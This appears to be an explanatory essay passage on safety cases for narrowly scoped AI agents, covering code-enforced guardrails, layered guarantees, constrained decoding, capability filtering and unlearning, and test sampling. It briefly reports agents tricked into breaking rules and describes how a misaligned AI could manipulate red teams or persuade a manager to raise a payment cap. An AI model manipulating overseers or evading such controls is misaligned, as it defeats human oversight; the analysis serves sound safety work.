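|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
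| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

When simulated users tried to trick the medical assistant into breaking a rule, it broke the rule in 62 percent of tasks when it had eight specific tools. The rate was 78 percent when it had general-purpose tools for sending web requests instead.

With guardrails on, the number of violations was zero in every case. This follows from the design rather than from measurement, because the code rejects any request that breaks one of the rules. It is therefore an exposure claim, and it depends on the code being correct. It doesn't cover rules that code cannot enforce.

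The measured gains in task success are slightly surprising, since people often assume that guardrails get in an agent's way. Hong and colleagues think the agents did better because a blocked request returned an error message explaining what was wrong, so the agent could try something else. The gains for the in-car and medical assistants in the table were statistically significant, but the airline gains were not, and for GPT-5 the airline difference was one task out of 50. The safest reading is that simple guardrails did not harm the agents' work on these tests and may have helped.

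The 74 percent figure needs more caution. It counts every rule equally, but one unenforceable rule may matter more than ten enforceable ones. For example, a medical assistant that never opens the wrong patient's record can still invent a test result. Language models wrote the medical rules, partly through an automated hazard analysis, because the original benchmark had none. A hospital's real rules might give a different percentage. The models tested are also fairly old. GPT-5 broke far fewer airline rules than GPT-4o, and newer models may break fewer still, but a company that needs to rule out a particular action would still want code to block it.

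### Guarantees in a chain

A safety case for the refund agent has to combine claims about several different things that must go right. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues proposed one way to do this in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (May 2026). Each layer of protection has a contract that guarantees some property with a stated probability if the layer's assumption holds. The guarantee of one layer supplies the assumption of the next.

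In one example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting. Before the robot observes its surroundings, the user layer checks its plan against the request, the home's policies and ethical rules. The operational layer then checks whether the robot is inside its operational design domain. It blocks the visit to Room 15 because a medical procedure is under way there, but allows the robot to use a dim corridor at reduced speed. The functional layer controls the robot's movement, for example by stopping it when a resident steps in front of it.

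The operational layer also limits how freely the robot can act within the domain where it is allowed to act. The researchers call these limits an autonomy envelope, which consists of a level of autonomy, a set of permitted actions and tools, and a maximum time before the next checkpoint.

Leaving the domain "invalidates all downstream guarantees", even if the robot is physically able to carry on. The functional layer's guarantee that the robot won't hit anyone, for example, depends on a certain speed, lighting and layout. The same reasoning is useful for the refund agent, as long as one checks what each guarantee depends on. If the shop has tested the agent's decisions only in English and a customer writes in Portuguese, any claim about the quality of those decisions is no longer supported. The $5,000 limit still holds, because it depends only on every refund going through the payment service.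 If the shop buys another retailer and connects the agent to that company's payment system, the limit is no longer guaranteed either, even though the model and the cap are unchanged.

Like a robotaxi, an agent may fail to notice that it has left its domain. Bensalem and colleagues cite tests in which leading language models failed to recognise about 12 percent of plainly out-of-domain requests and about 71 percent of disguised ones. They assume a purpose-built checker would do better than a language model working alone.

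They illustrate the arithmetic with success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the three layers. The layers then fail 5, 10 and 8 percent of the time. In the worst case these failures never coincide, so the robot fails 23 percent of the time, and the guaranteed minimum is:

P(safe) ≥ 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

The minimum doesn't require the layers to fail independently, which helps when the same language model works in several of them and may mislead them all at once. One weak layer limits the minimum even when the others are strong. If the operational layer drops to 0.75, the minimum falls to 0.62, and raising both other layers to 0.99 only brings it up to 0.73.

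These figures are illustrative, and the paper contains no experiments. A robot that might fail almost a quarter of the time would be unacceptable in a care home. For the total to fall to one failure in a thousand, which Bloomfield and Rushby would still call weak, each layer could fail only about one time in 3,000. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good method for estimating such probabilities for language-model agents, because each step depends on the ones before it. Anyone who replaces the model also has to estimate the probabilities again. The framework covers only single agents.

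The paper's stronger claim is that any safe agent needs all three layers, because the necessary information becomes available at three times: before the agent looks at the world, after it has looked, and while it is acting. This is plausible for a robot arm that hands someone a glass, but less convincing for the refund agent, because a refund either goes through or doesn't, with no movement in between to control.

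### Which type of safety argument is this?

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts arguments for the safety of advanced AI into four types. An inability argument claims that a system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument claims that the control measures around the system would prevent it from causing one. A trustworthiness argument claims that the system would behave well even though it could cause substantial harm. A deference argument relies on credible AI advisers' judgment that the system is safe.

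The refund argument is a small control argument. It can't be an inability argument, because the same model could lose far more than $5,000 if somebody connected it to a bank. The cap doesn't protect against refused refunds, so for those the shop needs evidence of how the model behaves, which brings the argument closer to a trustworthiness argument.

The size of the possible loss also matters. The shop can choose a loss it is willing to bear and earn the money back later. Clymer and colleagues were concerned with catastrophes, for which there may be no tolerable L and listing all the consequences is much harder.

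*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases for the most advanced models would rely on inability, because developers already had ways to test for dangerous abilities. It described the other three types as lacking well-established methods and real-world stress tests. Businesses have long limited how much a clerk can pay out, but that experience may not carry over to an advanced AI system, which might be better than most clerks at getting round the limits.

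*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect control arguments to weaken as AI systems become more capable. Both inability and control arguments assume that a system's abilities stay below some threshold. To support a control argument about manipulation, a red team (people who attack the safeguards as the AI might) has to find attacks at least as good as any the AI would find. Once the AI is about as capable as human experts, it becomes hard to defend the claim that the red team has done so. Safety cases would then have to rely on the AI's trustworthiness.

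The cap in the payment service is less exposed to this problem than most safeguards, since it rejects a $101 refund no matter how the model words the request. But if the refund agent can message staff as well as customers, it might persuade a manager to raise the cap, so the shop's list of permitted actions has to specify whom the agent can message.

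## Do fixed output formats restore a claim about competence?

A payment cap limits what a wrong decision costs the insurer, but the insurer still doesn't know how often its model is wrong. This is hard to measure partly because a general-purpose model can respond to a claim with almost anything, including a question or three paragraphs with no decision. The operator can prevent this by requiring every output to fit a fixed schema, such as a closed list of answers or a form with typed fields. The job then looks much more like the narrow tasks that engineers already know how to measure.

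### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The software around it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities just before the software picks.

Suppose the insurer builds a claim sorter that may answer only "pay", "reject" or "refer", where "refer" sends the claim to a human. Before any claim arrives, software compiles this rule into an automaton, a set of states with arrows showing what text may come next. The arrows from the first state lead to the three permitted words, after which the output must stop. A format like JSON, which stores data in named fields, needs a larger automaton that also tracks open brackets. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that the software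 uses the automaton to mask every token that would provably lead to an output outside the permitted format.

Masking sets the probability of those tokens to zero. The software then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as a formula, which in simplified notation is:

P_C(s) = P(s) / Z if token s is allowed, and 0 if it is not

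Z is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. Suppose the model gives "pay" 0.40, "reject" 0.20 and "refer" 0.10, and spreads the other 0.30 over openings such as "Based on the photographs". Z is then 0.70, and dividing by Z gives the three answers probabilities of about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

Constrained decoding needs no retraining. According to *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), it works with any model that writes token by token, as long as the software has access to the model's probabilities for the next token. Services such as OpenAI's did not reveal these at the time, but several providers now offer constrained decoding themselves.

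A fixed format guarantees that other software can parse the output. Like a payment cap, this guarantee holds however bad the model is, as long as the enforcing code works. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tested six constrained-decoding systems, which do this enforcing, with about 10,000 schemas from real use and found gaps in what they could handle. A long JSON output can also hit a length limit and be cut off before it is complete. Neither problem is likely to affect a sorter with three one-word answers.

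### Valid but wrong

An output can have the required form (syntactic correctness) but not the right content (semantic correctness). *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) measures the difference with a simulated restaurant, where four models turned 300 customers' requests into structured orders. Li ran each model twice, once with the format only requested in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it. Li counted an order as correct only if every detail matched, and separately counted unsafe acceptances, in which the model accepted an order that conflicted with the customer's allergy or diet, or that included something the restaurant didn't offer.

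| Model | Valid format when requested | Valid format when enforced | Right order when enforced | Unsafe acceptance when enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7% | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

Enforcing the format made every output valid, but in one of them Gemma accepted satay noodles for a customer who had just mentioned a peanut allergy. Enforcement also reduced unsafe acceptances significantly for Llama and Gemma, though not to zero. The menu had only seven items and the models are small or old by current standards, so the percentages wouldn't carry over to a real restaurant.

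Stronger models show a similar gap. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents into JSON. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score. Its outputs fitted the schema 99.3 percent of the time, but only 79.8 percent of the individual values were right, and fewer than half of the records were entirely right. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the scoring was strict enough to count "United States" as wrong where the reference answer was "American". *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) also reports substantial errors in the reference answers of every public benchmark of this kind that it examined. The company behind *The Structured Output Benchmark* ranks its own model in it.

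Masking can make errors harder to notice. An unmasked model that can't make sense of a claim may write something rambling, which the insurer's software fails to parse and passes to a person. Masking forces the model to produce one of three words that the software can parse, even if the answer is wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes this worrying case as "wrong answer, valid schema".

Li recommends that ordinary code check each order against the menu and the safety policy before anything happens. This check will catch the satay noodles only if the model recorded the peanut allergy. With the format enforced, the models made errors in recording allergies in 4.7 percent of all cases.

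### Scoring the claim sorter

The three answers do make the sorter's error rate much easier to measure. If it wrote letters, somebody would have to read each one and work out what it had decided. Instead, the insurer can collect past claims, have experienced staff decide each one, and count how often the sorter agrees, as it would with any classifier (a program that sorts things into fixed categories). A test on 1,000 claims might give these invented results:

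| | Sorter pays | Sorter rejects | Sorter refers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 valid claims | 720 | 16 | 64 |
| 200 invalid claims | 10 | 150 | 40 |

The sorter makes 26 wrong decisions, an overall error rate of 2.6 percent. It rejects 2 percent of valid claims and pays 5 percent of invalid ones, though 200 invalid claims give only a rough estimate of the second rate. These separate rates are more informative than the overall rate because the payment cap limits the cost of wrong payments but not of wrong rejections. The insurer should also report the 104 referrals, because a sorter could avoid all errors by referring every claim, which would save no work.

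So far the model decides when to refer a claim, and nothing ties that choice to a particular error rate. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, instead uses data to set the rule for referral. In this version the model chooses only between "pay" and "reject", and the software decides which claims to refer.

The insurer sets aside 999 claims whose right answers it knows and that were not used to build the sorter. For each claim, the software computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 950th as a threshold, q. When a new claim arrives, the software scores "pay" and "reject" as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to each, and keeps each answer whose score is at most q. If exactly one answer remains, the software acts on it. If both or neither remain, it refers the claim to a human.

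If q is 0.7, the software keeps any answer with a probability of at least 0.3. It pays a claim if the model gives "pay" a probability of 0.9 and "reject" 0.1. It refers the claim if the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45.

The method guarantees that:

P(the software keeps the right answer) ≥ 0.95

This follows from how the scores rank. If the new claim is of the same kind as the other 999, the score of its right answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 1,000, so it has at least a 95 percent chance of being among the lowest 950. A poor model leads to more referrals, but the 95 percent minimum still holds.

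The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, however. The 5 percent is a share of all claims, so if the software refers half of them, up to 10 percent of its automatic decisions could be wrong. It is also an average across valid and invalid claims. With four valid claims for every invalid one, the software could drop the right answer for 1 percent of valid claims and 21 percent of invalid ones and still meet the target. The insurer can fix this imbalance by calculating a separate threshold for each class, if it has enough invalid claims.

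The method also assumes exchangeability, which means roughly that the new claim could just as well have been one of the 999 and that the order in which the claims arrived doesn't matter. This is reasonable if the insurer draws all 1,000 claims at random from the same month's post, but less reasonable for next year's claims.

### Does the format make the decisions worse?

A model that must answer in one word can't write out its reasoning first. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with formats such as JSON and found that stricter formats generally lowered scores on reasoning tasks. One cause was the order of the fields. In a puzzle about the last letters of people's names, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every JSON-mode response, so it answered before doing any reasoning.

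On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as free text, and sometimes better. For example, it made Gemini 1.5 Flash considerably better at choosing a patient's diagnosis from a list of 49. Tam and colleagues suspect that limiting the possible answers prevented some mistakes. That is encouraging for the claim sorter, although some insurance claims also need a fair amount of reasoning about dates and policy terms.

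Kurt sharply criticized the reasoning results in *Say What You Mean*, written for .txt, a company that sells structured generation. He pointed out that the prompts for the two conditions differed, and that a JSON prompt he examined mentioned neither JSON nor the required fields. With better prompts, Llama-3-8B scored 1 to 4 percentage points higher on three reasoning tasks when the software enforced the format. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reproduced this finding for Llama but not for GPT-4o-mini. With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 93 percent in free text and 66 percent with an enforced schema on a task that involved tracking objects through a series of swaps.

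In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from that of enforcing it. Across six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), the request alone lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for the masking that enforces the format. The request barely lowered scores for three of the four commercial models they tested.

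Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that the accuracy lost to a fixed format depends on how close a task is to a model's limits. On hard competition mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well with and without a detailed JSON form. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7 to 52.5 percent with the form, largely because it hit the length limit. The more capable Claude Opus 4.7 also dropped on a harder competition, from 96.2 to 91.0 percent, but the difference was only seven problems out of 133. Haiku recovered most of its loss when it reasoned freely before filling in the form. Lee and colleagues also found that this order recovers most of the lost accuracy.

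Nguyen and colleagues (October 2026) are the most favourable to constrained decoding. They prove that if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same, and the schema permits the right answer, masking can't reduce the probability of that answer, because it divides that probability by the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step, which is never greater than 1. In their experiments, extra rules about which answers could be valid, such as requiring exactly four letters, improved results by up to 17.4 percent.

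Other researchers have shown that masking distorts a model's choices, which may seem to contradict this proof. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example using strings of five binary digits. The grammar accepts 17 strings, and only 00000 begins with a zero. If the model gives every five-digit string the same probability, 00000 should come up one time in 17. With masking, it comes up half the time, because the first digit is a zero half the time and the mask then forces the remaining digits to be zeros.

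Something similar could happen to the claim sorter. Suppose the model gives "pay" a probability of 0.30 and the fragment "re" 0.60, and that without the mask "re" would have begun "reasonable claim, pay it" nine times in ten. The mask allows "re" because it begins "reject" and "refer", but then permits only those two endings. The sorter answers "pay" 33 percent of the time, whereas a person reading the free text would have found a decision to pay 84 percent of the time. This is consistent with the proof. In the proof, answers in the wrong format count as wrong, so the relevant change is an increase from 30 percent to 33.

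With three answers, the software can easily fix this by computing the probability of each complete answer and rescaling those probabilities, which here gives "pay" about 83 percent. For longer outputs, it would have to add up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical. Letting the model write an unconstrained draft first takes less computation. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), a draft raised a very small model's score on school mathematics under a strict JSON format from 15.24 to 39.0 percent.

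### Adding a free-text field

So it probably makes sense to let the sorter write out its reasoning before it answers. If nobody acts on that text, the insurer can still score the final word, and its claim about the sorter's decisions is no weaker.

The claim about competence becomes weaker if the insurer adds a field that explains the decision to the customer. The schema guarantees only that this field contains text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible explanations that are 100 tokens long, including some that misquote the policy or promise a payment next month. The insurer can still report how often the sorter wrongly rejects an insurance claim, but that rate doesn't cover correct rejections with false explanations. People or a second model would have to judge a sample of the explanations to measure how often those occur, and these judges would also make mistakes.

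The insurer could instead write a dozen explanations in advance and have the model choose one. The field would then be a closed choice again, so the insurer could score it the same way it scores the decision. The letters would be less personal, and some customers would get an explanation that only roughly fits their case.

### Thirty choices in a row

Even closed choices become hard to assess when a model makes many of them in succession. Suppose an agent handles each claim from start to finish. At every step it picks one of 20 permitted calls, such as opening a document or requesting a photograph, and it takes 30 steps. If the calls have no details to fill in, the number of possible sequences is:

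20³⁰ ≈ 10³⁹

Checking a billion sequences a second would take more than two trillion times the age of the universe.

The insurer could test a sample, as it did with the sorter, but it would have to sample whole runs. If each step were right 99 percent of the time and errors were independent, all 30 steps would be right in only about 74 percent of claims. In practice, an error can affect later steps. If the agent files a photograph under the wrong policy at step 3, it works from the wrong file at step 4, and tests of single steps may never have included that situation. The 99 percent therefore applies only to the tested situations, which may differ from those the agent creates.

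Long runs are much less of a problem for rules enforced by code. For example, a guard can require an identity check before any payment and allow only one payment per claim. It only has to record whether the check has taken place and whether a payment has gone out, and the rules then hold for all 10³⁹ sequences. The insurer can therefore rule out a second payment however long the run is, but measuring how often the agent handles a claim correctly gets harder as the run gets longer.

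### The inputs stay open

The one-step sorter gives the insurer a task it can measure and a closed set of actions. The clinic's assistant in the earlier example had neither for its advice. But the schema doesn't limit what people send in. A claim may arrive as an email in Polish, a blurred receipt or a PDF containing instructions to the model, and the sorter will return one of its three words for each.

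Accuracy can vary widely with the input even when the required output is similar. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, the best models got 83.0 percent of values right on Wikipedia passages, 67.2 percent on text taken from scanned documents and 23.7 percent on transcripts of meetings. The models received all three as text, so difficulty processing images or audio doesn't explain the drop. The transcripts were much longer, which made the facts harder to extract.

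The insurer can adjust its error estimate for some changes in the claims it receives. If half of them are now invalid instead of a fifth, but valid and invalid claims otherwise look the same as before, the error rates for each class still apply. The insurer can then calculate, without a new test, that the overall rate rises from 2.6 to 3.5 percent. But if fraudsters adopt a new kind of forged invoice that the sorter accepts half the time, the 5 percent figure is wrong. The conformal guarantee also fails, because the new claims no longer resemble the 999 used to set the threshold. The sorter's outputs would still fit the required format, so checking the format would not reveal the problem.

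The insurer could also restrict the inputs by accepting claims only through a web form, with a date, an amount, a policy number and a cause of loss chosen from a menu. That would be closer to a robotaxi's list of roads and weather, although customers could still lie on the form. The form would remove much of the reason for using a general-purpose model, which was useful because it could read the Polish email and the blurred receipt.

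## Can the model's abilities be narrowed instead?

The limits described so far don't reduce the model's abilities. The insurer's claim sorter can return only "pay", "reject" or "refer", but the model inside it could still write software or explain how a virus spreads. The alternative, which Bostrom called stunting, is to weaken the system itself. A developer can leave material out of the training data, confine or delete knowledge inside the network, or replace the general model with a small one trained for a single job.

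### Leaving material out of the training data

A language model gets its factual knowledge from the text it is trained on, so the obvious way to keep it from learning about a subject is to remove text on that subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology related to biological weapons. Their software checked every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". The stricter of two filters removed every document that contained two or more of these terms, which came to about 8 percent of the main training set. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, both with and without the removed text.

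The researchers tested the models on public questions about this kind of biology, as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Guessing on the original multiple-choice test should score 25 percent, but always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They showed no drop on tests of common sense, reading or general knowledge outside biology.

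Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove harmful documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Scores on other subjects did not fall significantly. The size of the effect depends partly on how much a developer is willing to remove, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred on the side of removing too much.

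Removing whole documents from training data wastes useful text, because an article about water-efficient farming may contain one sentence about salmonella. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, treating medicine as the unwanted subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse than an ordinary model in biology, and about the same in other subjects.

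Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of its open-weight model, but that AI companies disclose little about how they filter.

### Confining knowledge to part of the network

With filtering, the developer needs accurate labels for an enormous amount of text and has to train a separate model for every combination of subjects it wants to leave out. Gradient routing is an attempt to avoid both problems.

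In ordinary training, each batch of text produces a gradient, a set of small adjustments that can change any weight in the network. With gradient routing, the developer reserves part of the network for an unwanted subject and lets text on that subject adjust only that part. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which deletes most of what the model learned about the subject.

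*Gradient Routing* (2024) tested the idea on virology in a 0.7-billion-parameter model. After the deletion and some retraining on virology, the model's prediction error was still 0.182 higher than normal on text related to bioweapons, but only 0.032 higher on general text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter version to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. It removed more biology than filtering did at any given level of general knowledge, but training took about 5 percent more computing power to reach the same general performance.

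The method also works better than filtering when labels are missing. Once the reserved part has specialised in biology, unlabelled biology text mostly adjusts that part too, so deleting that part removes much of what the model learned from the text. If a filter misses the same text, the whole network can learn from it.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained a model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. After a single training run, they could switch each module on or off separately. The model closely matched separately filtered models, which would have needed five times as much training to cover five combinations. When the researchers removed half the labels, the model with its modules off predicted the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through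 training, while a filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through.

Much of the skill in predicting a virology paper is general English and general science, which the model keeps, so sixty percent is a better result than it may sound for a model that is supposed to lack the subject. Roland and colleagues suggest this retained skill is why removal looked more complete in their larger models, which had up to 5 billion parameters.

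With such modules, a provider could set a model's abilities separately for each deployment. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights and differ in the safeguards around them. The provider could instead serve the insurer a model with virology switched off inside the network, leaving less for a clever prompt to unlock. Nobody has shown that this works in a large commercial model. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text rather than what the models could do, and they don't know whether later training to follow instructions would blur the separation. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied the technique to models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, but to remove unwanted behaviours rather than a field of knowledge.

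### How long does the reduction last?

A developer with a finished model can try unlearning, which is further training to suppress a subject. This takes far less computation than starting again, but the knowledge tends to come back. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of additional training, or fewer, could consistently undo earlier safeguards of this kind. In their own tests, a safeguard added after training quickly stopped working even when the model was trained further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Their filtered models gained nothing from the Wikipedia text, and still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the unwanted biology.

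Two other experiments, one by Shilov and colleagues and one in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), measured how much text on the missing subject a model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. In addition to filtering, Glarou and Jaggi used some of the removed medical documents at regular intervals during training to push the model away from predicting medical text.

| Subject and model | Method | Tokens needed to catch up |
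|---|---|---|
| Biology, 254 million parameters | Unlearning | 13 million |
| | Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| | Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| | Gradient routing | 92 million |
| Medicine, 1 billion parameters | Filtering | 0.10 million |
| | Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| | Filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

The comparisons within each experiment are informative, but the absolute numbers depend heavily on how the researchers retrained the models. A single training step in the biology experiment used about 260,000 biology tokens, more than twice what the filtered medical model needed in total. Glarou and Jaggi also looked for the settings that restored each model's knowledge fastest. Neither 92 million nor 300 million tokens is therefore a general measure of the protection that filtering provides. Every model in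 the table caught up eventually, and the suppressed one did so after only 0.01 percent as many tokens as its original training used. Suppression also weakened the model's biology slightly more than filtering alone did.

Tests of unlearning often miss these problems. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) point out in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* that existing benchmarks don't actively try to extract the supposedly removed information, and don't check whether the model can still answer harmless questions about closely related topics.

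How much durability matters depends on who can retrain the model. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, but the insurer's customers can only send claims to its model. Even a shallow reduction might hold against them, although unlearned knowledge has sometimes resurfaced through prompts alone. Durability is also useful as evidence. If a model is slow to regain an ability even when someone trains it to, the ability was probably missing rather than hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such results could support the inability arguments that Clymer and colleagues described.

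### What a filtered model can still do

A model can use facts it never learned if somebody puts them in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions about hazardous biology together with a passage containing the answer, and the models did well. A safeguard added after training stopped the models from using such passages, but it failed when someone retrained the model as well as supplying a passage.

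An agent that can search the web could look up dangerous knowledge that its developer left out of the model's training data, so it becomes more important to restrict where the agent can act. Limits on what the agent reads can't remove what an ordinary model already knows, but they can keep a filtered model from getting the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect the model to databases of sensitive biology only for users it trusts.

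Some dangerous abilities can't be removed without losing useful ones. To fix a security hole, a programmer has to find it and understand what an attacker could do with it. A developer can remove papers about hacking from the training data, but a model that is good at reading and writing code will still have most of the skill an attacker needs. The cybersecurity module that Roland and colleagues built held what the model learned from research papers, while what it learned from general code went into the part that always stays on. They acknowledge that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

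Filtering also seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). O'Brien and colleagues think this is because a scientific fact is precise and comes from relatively few documents, whereas a model can be rude, or try to help with a harmful request, without any particular knowledge.

Removing the obvious documents may not be enough for larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as a related open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that looks harmless.

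At best, filtering, gradient routing and unlearning support the conclusion that a model lacks one hazardous ability, as long as nobody retrains it or supplies the missing information. That could be valuable to a provider worried about bioweapons. But the insurer would learn nothing from it about how often the model pays forged claims, and a model with no knowledge of virology could still tell the clinic's patient with a tight chest to take an antacid.

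### Small models trained for one job

The insurer could instead stop using a general-purpose model to sort claims. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that agents spend much of their time on a few specialised tasks with little variation, and that small language models are good enough for many of these. *Exstill* (2026), a paper promoting a new processor, cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that a model with 7 billion parameters would be 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They also estimate that small models could handle 40 to 70 percent of the calls to large models in three agent systems. These estimates come from people arguing for small models, so the insurer would want to see results on its own claims.

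Chen and colleagues compared two classifiers on a task that resembles claim sorting, filtering harmful documents out of training data. One was a small model trained on labelled examples, and the other was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that worked from written instructions. On artificial test documents, the small model had an F1 score of 0.94 and the large one 0.96. F1 combines the share of harmful documents a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1. On real training data, however, the small model did better alone than with the large one as a second check, so the artificial test was a poor guide to real documents.

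Rathi and Radford needed a classifier to identify medical tokens. A pair of models with 122 million parameters in total, trained partly on medical papers, reached an F1 score of 0.877, while a general model with 395 million parameters reached 0.812. A similar pair trained without medical papers scored 0.880, so a design suited to the task seems to have mattered more than the medical papers.

A small model is also easier to test. If it costs 10 to 30 times less to run, the insurer can run 10 to 30 times as many test claims for the same money, which makes the sampling error in its estimate roughly three to five times smaller. Experienced staff still have to decide the right answer for each claim, though, and that work doesn't get cheaper. If the insurer runs the model on its own computers, it also decides when the model changes, so a supplier can't suddenly make its test results out of date.

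Of the three approaches, only this one is meant to make the model competent at the job. The insurer trains the model on the job itself and can then measure its error rate to support a claim that it is competent. Neither the model's size nor the narrowness of the job is evidence of competence.

A small model isn't necessarily narrow, either. Developers often make a specialised model by training a small general one further on the task, and the specialised model may keep many of the general one's other abilities. The insurer would need separate evidence to say that its sorter couldn't, for example, write malicious code.

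A model trained only on its task may also fall short, because narrow tasks can depend on broad understanding. Suppose a customer writes that she left the bath running when her son fell off his bike, and that the flat below now has a brown ceiling. To sort this claim, the model has to work out that water leaked through the floor and that the damage belongs to a neighbour, neither of which she says. Roland and colleagues found some evidence of this dependence at a more basic level. An older design with a separate module for each subject and no shared general part did poorly when some subjects had little data, because every module had to learn basic language separately.

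The insurer might therefore use a small model to sort routine claims and pass unusual ones to a general model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* favours this kind of mix where a job needs general conversational ability. The small model's error rate would then apply only to the claims it handles itself. The claim about the brown ceiling would go to the general model, and the insurer would have fewer past examples of such claims to test that model on.

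## Can testing before release cover the inputs a scoped deployment will meet?

Suppose a patient's message to the clinic's assistant is 50 tokens long, which is two or three sentences. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the number of possible messages of that length is:

100,000⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰

Nearly all of these possible messages are gibberish, but even if only one in 10²⁰⁰ made sense, 10⁵⁰ sensible messages would remain. The clinic's narrow purpose makes messages about sore throats common and messages about tax law rare, but it doesn't reduce the number of possible messages, because a patient can still paste in a tax form, a poem or three weeks of blood-pressure readings. The clinic therefore has to test a sample of messages and work out what it can claim from the results.

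### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the assistant fails on a message drawn at random from those that patients send. If the clinic tests n such messages, the chance that the assistant passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The clinic wants to know how large p could be without making a perfect score very surprising, so it sets that chance at 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

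p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the clinic can claim with 95 percent confidence that the assistant fails less than about once in 1,000 messages. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95 percent means that if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, at most 5 percent of 3,000-test runs would produce no failures.

The table adds the time a doctor would need to check the answers, at an assumed five minutes each.

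| Clean tests | Failure rate supported, with 95% confidence | Time to check the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | below 1 in 100 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | below 1 in 1,000 | 250 hours |
| 3 million | below 1 in a million | 125 working years |

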